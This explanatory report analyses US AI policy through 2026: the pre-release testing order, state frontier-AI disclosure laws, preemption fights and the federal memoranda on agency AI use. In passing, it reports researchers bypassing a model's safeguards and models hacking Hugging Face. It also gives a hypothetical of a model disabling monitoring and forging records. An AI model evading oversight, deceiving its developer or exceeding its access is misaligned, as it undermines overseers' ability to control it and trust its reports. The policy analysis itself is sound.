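*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists the 30-day access period as one of two notable differences between the signed order and the May draft. A shorter review costs developers less, because they lose sales every week they wait, but it also gives testers less time to discover what a new model can do.

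### Two releases in June

Two of the best-known AI companies had trouble with the government before the program was ready. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

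Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the dispute. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, it found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave users no new capability. Anthropic had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but it named the models it used, which makes the claim easier to check.

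The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Part of the problem was that developers and officials had no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting one. Under their proposal, a bypass would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools don't, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find.

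On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received access the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

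CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He had earlier criticized the partner list, saying he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

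### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on August 1. A White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration did not publish it. On August 4, officials went through the text with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

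What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, includes these points:

- A covered frontier model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework has no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework.
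- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that are close to release instead of early versions. Testing these later models gives more relevant results, since developers often change a model's abilities and safeguards late in development. But it leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

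Later reports give few details about how the program is working. On August 27, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed, among other unknowns, whether a company in the program may share its model with foreign governments.

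The public may also learn less from CAISI than before. Officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. We therefore know that the agencies finished a framework and companies accepted it, but not how many models the agencies have tested under it or whether any result has changed a release.

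### One model under four policies

One way to compare the policies is to apply them to a hypothetical company that has trained a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws. The company plans to sell access to it online and keep the weights private.

| Policy | What the company has to do | What it can choose to do | What the policy allows officials to do about the release |
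|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 report | Nothing specific to AI | Tell the government about its progress | Nothing |
| 2023 Biden order | Report its training plans, its protection of the weights and its red-team results | Let the AI Safety Institute test the model | Read the reports |
| 2025, after the revocation | Nothing specific to AI | Let CAISI test the model | Discuss test results with the company |
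| 2026 testing order | Nothing specific to AI | Ask whether the model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access and help choose trusted partners | Test the model and help choose who gets it first |

Officials could not have used the policy itself to forbid the release in any of these years. The policies differed mainly in how much officials would know about the model beforehand and whether the company had to tell them.

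If the company had stopped training at 15 trillion tokens, the model would have fallen below Biden's 2023 threshold. It could still be a covered frontier model under Trump's 2026 approach, because the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability directly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, prefers the 2026 approach for this reason. It calls a benchmark that can detect a dangerous ability a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's order.

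If the company instead published the larger model's weights, Biden's rule would still have applied, but the 2026 framework reportedly would not. If the model were poor at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon, Biden's rule would have required its developer to report, but a benchmark for hacking ability would not detect that danger.

### Secret thresholds

Under Biden, a developer could work out for itself whether the reporting rule applied to it, whereas under Trump it has to ask the government, and outsiders cannot check the answer. People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation have objected to the decision to keep even the unclassified parts of the program private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called it "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would learn neither the criteria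 nor the reasoning behind any result.

Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend. If officials published it, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. This argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework. Knowing how a hospital network qualifies as a trusted partner would help an attacker little, and a company that did not get early access has good reason to ask how partners are chosen.

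The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the classified benchmark but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Agencies would keep the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, though the federation expects this to be manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff. The centers do not depend on AI companies for money, but they would be less independent of the government because they work under contract for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

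Secrecy also limits what the public learns about accidents. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents. The final framework has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026). A review shortly before release would also come too late to prevent such harm, because companies use their models internally for some time before releasing them.

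### Hacking and other dangers

Trump's order addresses fewer dangers than Biden's. Biden asked about hacking, biological weapons, self-replication and the evasion of human control, while Trump told agencies to measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, contrasts the order with the wider range of risks in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. These include chemical and biological attacks, the loss of human control over AI systems, and mass job losses.

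One reply is that a test works best when the testers know what they are looking for. Officials can give a model software with known flaws and count how many it finds. They would struggle to write a comparable test for mass job losses, which depend on how thousands of employers use a model. Mythos had also just made hacking an urgent danger. CAISI does assess biological risks under its own agreements with developers, and the "national security risks" in the unpublished framework may extend beyond hacking.

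These replies are better reasons to test for hacking first than to test only for hacking. Testers can also measure how much a model helps with biological work. A developer that declines CAISI's tests does not have to report any results of its own, though it would have had to under Biden.

The exclusion of open models is harder to explain on security grounds. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and add a new filter because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards, so testing before release is, if anything, more valuable for such a model. The exclusion does spare smaller developers and researchers who rely on open models delays. The gap in testing is also smaller as long as open models remain less capable, because the companies with the most advanced models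 mostly keep their weights private.

### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

The most contested question about the program is whether it is voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but the subtitle refers to its "mandatory implications". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026) goes further, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 to argue that the administration had created an involuntary approval system.

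The White House rejects this description. Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, but it also included an official's reply that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Section 3(c) of the order supports the official. So does Just Security's explanation of the law, which is that Trump invoked no statute that would let him require licenses, so courts would quickly stop an attempt to do so under this order.

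But a court can only strike down a requirement that someone challenges, and if a company agrees to a delay that officials ask for, there is no requirement to challenge. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic amounted to a threat against every other developer, and that OpenAI must have noticed them two weeks before it accepted limits on GPT-5.6. The timing is consistent with that argument, but nobody has produced evidence that officials made such a threat to OpenAI. The company may also have agreed because it wanted a good relationship with the government or thought the extra testing was useful. Altman's praise for the testers is consistent with those motives, but he would have had reason to be polite even if the company had felt threatened.

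Critics worry most about how a president could use this influence. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned before Trump signed the order that an administration with control over a company's access to revenue could extract concessions, including over what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a company's model when the president's family has invested in a competitor. Neither organization cites a case of the program being used this way. However, the secrecy would make such a case hard to detect, and the administration was already in a court fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk.

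Supporters of government testing reply that someone has to be able to act when a model is dangerous. The Center for American Progress largely agrees. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic, whose models were unavailable for more than two weeks, also wants the rules "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers.

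## State disclosure laws and the federal effort to override them

Congress has not written safety rules for frontier developers, but California, New York and Illinois have. Their laws require the largest AI companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and the states can fine companies that do not comply. Trump wants a single national standard and has tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI on their own. He seems to have discouraged some Republican-led states from passing new laws, but he has not overturned any of these three.

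### How a disclosure rule works

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, requires large AI developers to write a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, publish it on their websites and follow it. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

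When the company releases a new frontier model, it also publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The company writes these quarterly summaries itself, and the public cannot see them. Trump's testing program does not require companies to submit summaries of internal-use risks.

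The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks. A good-faith statement is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

California's law sets no minimum level of safety but holds companies to the promises in their published safety frameworks. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a competitor promises only to "consider" that danger. If both release such a model, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Publication works against that incentive, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and a company that weakens its own has to explain why.

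A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover job losses, biased decisions or ordinary fraud.

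Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

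These definitions leave out some serious events. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face would probably not have qualified either, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

### The three laws compared

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. The New York column below comes from the final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate. The Illinois thresholds come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final passage, and the penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark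 AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms the reporting deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions the fees.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
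| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents | The same, plus filing a disclosure statement with the state and paying a share of the regulator's costs | The same as California, plus an independent audit every year and the payment of fees and assessments |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
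| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office for missing or false disclosure statements | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |

The states use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Biden used in 2023, but they count later rounds of training as well as the original one. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and be covered. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties. They still have to publish basic facts about each frontier model and report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large developers.

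The fines are small for companies of this size. A business with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in less than 11 minutes. Fines for separate violations can add up. A lawsuit would also bring a company's safety record into court, which may worry the company more than the fine.

New York has gone furthest toward conventional regulation. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists its main owners and contact people. Missing or false statements carry a penalty of $1,000 a day. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also write rules. It could therefore add reporting requirements without new legislation.

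Illinois has done the most to check compliance. Outsiders cannot tell from a framework whether the company follows it, so California relies heavily on employees to report violations and forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who do. Illinois also protects these employees and adds an auditor. Under the earlier text of the bill, the auditor could see unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The company would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The audit covers compliance with the company's own procedures, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

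### One incident under two deadlines

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer with offices in California and New York finds that a model its programmers use has switched off monitoring software and forged the records to hide it. The incident materially increases catastrophic risk, so the company must report it in both states. An engineer notices missing records on Monday, March 1. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, the company has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the model deceived it. Investigators confirm the deception at 9 a.m. on March 10.

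| Event that starts the clock | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief, March 3 | March 6, 9 a.m. | March 18 |
| Confirmation, March 10 | March 13, 9 a.m. | March 25 |

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A cautious company would use the earlier date and report on Saturday, March 6, four days before its investigators finish. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which the law does not define, so a company could argue for a March 25 deadline. If the model also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours in either state to tell the police or another suitable authority.

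The shorter deadline gives officials a chance to respond while the danger still exists, but it also leads to more incomplete reports and false alarms. Both states let developers amend a report later, which makes filing early less risky. The public would learn little from the reports in either state, because they are exempt from public-records laws. Each state will publish only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

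### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious attempt to stop states from regulating AI began before any of these laws had passed. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions, without putting federal rules in their place. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because the special procedure for budget bills excludes provisions that have little to do with spending or taxes.

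Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, then decided that the exceptions were too weak. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the budget bill without it. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But the vote left states free to act, and California enacted SB 53 about three months later.

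### The executive order of December 2025

Trump next tried to restrain the states without a new law. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that "50 discordant" state standards would slow American companies in a race with foreign rivals. He gave several parts of the government separate tasks.

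The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list were to lose access to certain broadband funds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable services, was to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication. Trump also told agencies to examine whether they could withhold other grants from states unless those states agreed not to enforce AI laws that conflict with his policy.

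None of this canceled a state law. Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is none of these, so a company that disobeyed New York's law could not use the order as a defense. Trump's order reflects this limit, since it told the attorney general to sue, agencies to use their existing powers and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

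Trump suggested two legal grounds for a lawsuit, that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce or that they conflict with existing federal regulations. The first argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. The second argument is weak because no federal regulation covers what the three states require.

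Free speech is a more promising ground for challenging disclosure rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 also forces it to speak about a disputed subject. California could reply that describing how a company guards its model weights is much closer to reporting on product safety than to giving an opinion about hate speech.

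### What came of the order

Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that, six months after Trump signed the order, the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money. States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, including some from Republicans. The Illinois bill, whose sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the state as "pretty independent," passed almost unanimously.

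In August, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives the judge the government's views without making it a party to the case. The filing is in tension with the Take It Down Act, which Trump had signed to combat the publication of such images, although Minnesota's ban also targets the technology. In November, the department formed another task force, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

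Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold leftover broadband money from states with onerous AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress gave the broadband program $42.45 billion, and POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, a post on a telecommunications blog, puts the amount left after network construction at more than $20 billion. The qualification about federal law may matter a great deal. Lawfare explains that Trump relied on the parts of the broadband law that deal with approving states' plans and using the funds. Congress wrote those parts in 2021 to expand internet access and did not mention AI laws. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach clear conditions to grants, but a president who adds one needs authority from Congress.

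The FTC took a different approach. Trump had given it until March to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. It published a proposal on July 1, almost four months late, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out. The FTC (2026) reasons roughly as follows:

1. Customers expect an AI system to give accurate and objective answers.
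2. A company that secretly distorts the answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving them.
3. If a state law forces a company to distort accurate answers, the company cannot obey both that law and the federal ban on deception.
4. Federal law prevails, so the state law has no effect to the extent of the conflict.

Step 3 is the weak point, because a company that openly tells customers about the change may not be deceiving anyone and could then obey both laws. EPIC (2026) objects that complying with a consumer-protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. Jung (2026) had already warned in February, in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, that the agency's power was limited. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found that even supporters of preemption doubted the proposal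 would work.

The FTC's main example was a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which the state had replaced by the time the proposal came out. The weaker replacement, adopted in May 2026 under pressure from the state's Democratic governor, mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences important decisions about them. The FTC's theory would not apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because none of them requires a company to change a model's answers. The proposed FCC standard is much more relevant to them, but the power Congress gave the FCC over communication by wire and radio probably does not extend to the safety records of AI developers.

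Informal pressure may have achieved more than any of these legal tools. According to Levy, the White House told Utah lawmakers in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill modeled on the New York and California laws. The bill then stalled, though the memo may not have been the only reason. In Florida, the House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's proposals on chatbots, and its speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. Both legislatures did what Trump wanted without a lawsuit or a lost grant. Such pressure depends on loyalty to the president, so it is less useful in the three states that have passed frontier laws, all of which had Democratic governors.

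### The National Policy Framework of March 2026

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress in its National Policy Framework to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to pass federal protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. According to *Trump new ai policy framework* (2026), the administration says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

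The word "development" affects which state laws the override would cover. Laws on how landlords may use AI to choose tenants or how chatbots may talk to children regulate use. The frontier laws are the clearest targets because they regulate the companies that build the models. In his December order, Trump had promised not to ask Congress to override state laws on child safety or on the states' own purchase and use of AI.

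The framework is not legally binding, and Congress has not enacted it. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that two House members from different parties released a draft bill in June that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Leading members of both parties criticized the draft.

### One national rule or several state ones

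Trump's main argument for preemption is that complying with many different state laws is costly, especially for new companies. S&P Global reports that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide may well struggle to follow every law that applies to it.

This argument is much weaker against the frontier laws. Their main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which excludes almost every start-up. Most of the definitions are identical, so a developer could write one framework, have it audited for Illinois and send every incident report within 72 hours. The three states can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead, if it is at least as strict as theirs. New York would then ask only for a copy of each report. California has also used the argument for uniformity, since SB 53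 overrides city and county rules on the same subject.

A better objection is that one state can end up making policy for people elsewhere who did not elect its legislature. A company that trains one model for the whole country will tend to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. In a letter described by S&P Global, Representatives Evans and Langworthy called New York a "de facto national regulator". New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but that includes any model widely available online. The federal government also knows more about some of the dangers. State emergency offices do not have the classified intelligence that the NSA can use to judge a model's hacking ability.

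Supporters of state action answer that the alternative so far has been no binding rule. DeSantis, a Republican, made this point when he dismissed leaving AI to a federal government that was not acting. States can also try out different rules, and a later Congress could compare how Illinois's audits and California's reliance on employees worked. Opponents usually reply that a state's rules for frontier models have effects beyond its borders, so a badly designed one could slow development everywhere. These three laws mostly require companies to write things down, publish them and keep to them, so that problem is less serious than it would be if a state could block releases.

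Many state officials also want a federal law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). The disagreement is over whether federal rules should replace state rules or set a minimum that states can add to. Replacement is easier to defend when Congress imposes its own duties on developers. The House draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years but require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state rules for ten years without adding federal ones.

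## Limits on how the government itself uses AI

Presidents cannot bind private companies on their own, but they can give orders to federal agencies, and the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations have all done so to limit how officials use AI. Their orders cover work ranging from screening benefit claims to selecting military targets. The weakness of these orders is that a person harmed when an agency ignores one can rarely sue.

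### The 2016 advice and Trump's first-term order

Two recommendations in the 2016 report contain the main ideas of the later civilian rules. In recommendation 16, the National Science and Technology Council advised agencies to "take extra care" when AI makes or supports consequential decisions about individuals, and said they should have evidence that the system works and treats people fairly. Recommendation 17 extended this advice to AI that states and cities buy with federal grants, and also asked that those systems produce results transparently.

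The council wanted evidence because a system can be unfair without anyone intending it. It gave an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who imagined a model that detects false names and learns to flag any first name that appears only once in its data. The model would more often flag people from a small ethnic group with distinctive names.

Trump turned this kind of advice into an instruction with Executive Order 13960, which he signed on December 3, 2020. It set nine principles for agencies' use of AI, including accuracy, security, regular monitoring and clear responsibility. Agencies were to use AI where its benefits significantly outweighed its risks. They had to list their AI systems every year and fix or retire any that broke the principles. Trump exempted national security systems, research, and AI inside common products such as word processors.

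The order left agencies to decide how to test a system for accuracy or fairness, and they had a poor record of carrying out AI orders from this period. Biden kept the order in force, and it still applies.

### The Biden and Trump memoranda

Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) included managing the risks of the government's own AI among its eight principles. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued detailed rules in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to apply minimum checks to sensitive systems or stop using them.

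Trump's budget office replaced those rules on April 3, 2025, with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025). The new memorandum keeps much of Biden's structure, although its title suggests a change of priorities and it tells agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks". *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both Biden's 2024 memorandum and Trump's replacement to a decade of advocacy by researchers, companies and campaign groups. That advocacy led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding statement from the Biden White House, which influenced the 2024 memorandum.

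The law also requires some of this continuity. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the budget office to issue guidance of this kind, so Trump could rewrite Biden's memorandum but could not lawfully withdraw it without replacing it.

| Question | 2016 recommendations | Executive Order 13960 (2020) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses does it cover? | Consequential decisions about individuals | Most civilian uses, but not those of independent regulators | Uses that affect people's rights or safety, including at independent regulators | "High-impact" uses, including at independent regulators |
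| What checks does it require? | Evidence of efficacy and fairness (advice only) | Consistency with nine principles; a yearly list of systems | Impact assessment, real-world test, independent review, monitoring, tests for disparities between groups, notice, appeal and opt-out | Impact assessment, test before use, independent review, monitoring and appeal |
| Who can waive a check? | Nobody needs to | The order sets no procedure | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency's chief AI officer, with a separate exemption for pilots |
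| What happens to a system that fails? | Nothing specified | The agency fixes or retires it | The agency stops using it until it complies | The agency stops using it until it complies |

Both memoranda require the checks when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Each also lists uses that agencies must presume are covered. Biden's list applied to a system that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, whereas Trump's applies only if the output is a principal basis for it. An agency can therefore more easily argue under Trump's list that its software only assists staff. But it cannot avoid the checks just by having an employee sign each decision, because OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

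It has also become easier to take a system off the list. Under Biden, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not need the checks, and the officer had to support the decision with a written risk assessment and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Under Trump, another suitable official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The budget office sees the documents if it asks for them. Under both memoranda, agencies are to publish a summary of each decision.

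The waiver test is almost word for word the same. A chief AI officer may waive a check if it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid.

The largest cuts are to protections for people affected by a decision. Under Biden, OMB required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision about them, and usually to let them choose a human alternative. Agencies also had to measure whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, and to reject a system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. Trump's memorandum drops all four requirements. It still requires agencies to consider unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, and to provide human review and a chance to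 appeal where appropriate.

The deadlines weakened the checks further. Biden's deadline passed four months before Trump replaced the memorandum, and some agencies could have had extensions of up to a year. Trump then gave agencies 365 days to document that they had carried out the new checks. An agency that had done nothing by December 2024 but had an extension covering those four months could therefore have kept a doubtful system running until April 2026 without missing a deadline.

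### One benefits algorithm under four sets of rules

Suppose a federal agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. It buys software that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |

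The software classifies 94.9 percent of claims correctly, so a vendor could advertise it as 95 percent accurate, but 4,900 of the 6,700 people it flags, or 73 percent, are honest. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose 10,000 of the honest claimants belong to a group with distinctive names, as in Hardt's example. If the software flags 15 percent of them, it wrongly flags 1,500 people in that group and 3,400 of the other 88,000 honest claimants, or 3.9 percent. An honest person in the smaller group is nearly four times as likely to be flagged.

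Under the 2016 recommendations, the agency should have looked for evidence of both problems before using the software, but nobody would have checked whether it did. If a state had run the program with a federal grant, the agency could have required such evidence as a condition of the grant.

Under Executive Order 13960, the agency would have had to put the software on its annual list and compare it with the nine principles. The order did not specify which errors to count, so one official could have called the software inaccurate because of the 4,900 false accusations and retired it, while another could have approved it based on the 95 percent figure.

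M-24-10 would have left much less to the official's judgment. Detecting benefit fraud was on Biden's list, so the agency would have had to test the software under realistic conditions, and the test for disparities should have revealed the difference between the two groups. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have had to stop using the software for decisions. People who lost benefits would have received notice that AI was involved and a way to contest the result. But they could not have opted out, because OMB exempted systems used only to detect fraud or security incidents or to conduct criminal investigations. The exemption is reasonable, since people committing fraud could otherwise opt out to avoid detection.

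Under M-25-21, the software needs the checks if the agency suspends payment to everyone it flags, because the software is then a principal basis for the decision. If investigators use the flags only to choose which files to open first and then gather their own evidence, the agency can argue that the use is not high-impact, even though an honest claimant might still wait months for the investigation to end.

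Where the checks apply, the agency must test the software and offer human review, but it does not have to compare the error rates of the two groups or mention AI in the letter to the claimant. An appeal is less useful to someone who does not know that a statistical pattern, such as an uncommon name, led to the suspicion. The agency could also begin with a pilot in one region, which OMB exempts from the minimum checks if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. Even then, the agency should apply the checks where practical and let people opt out when possible.

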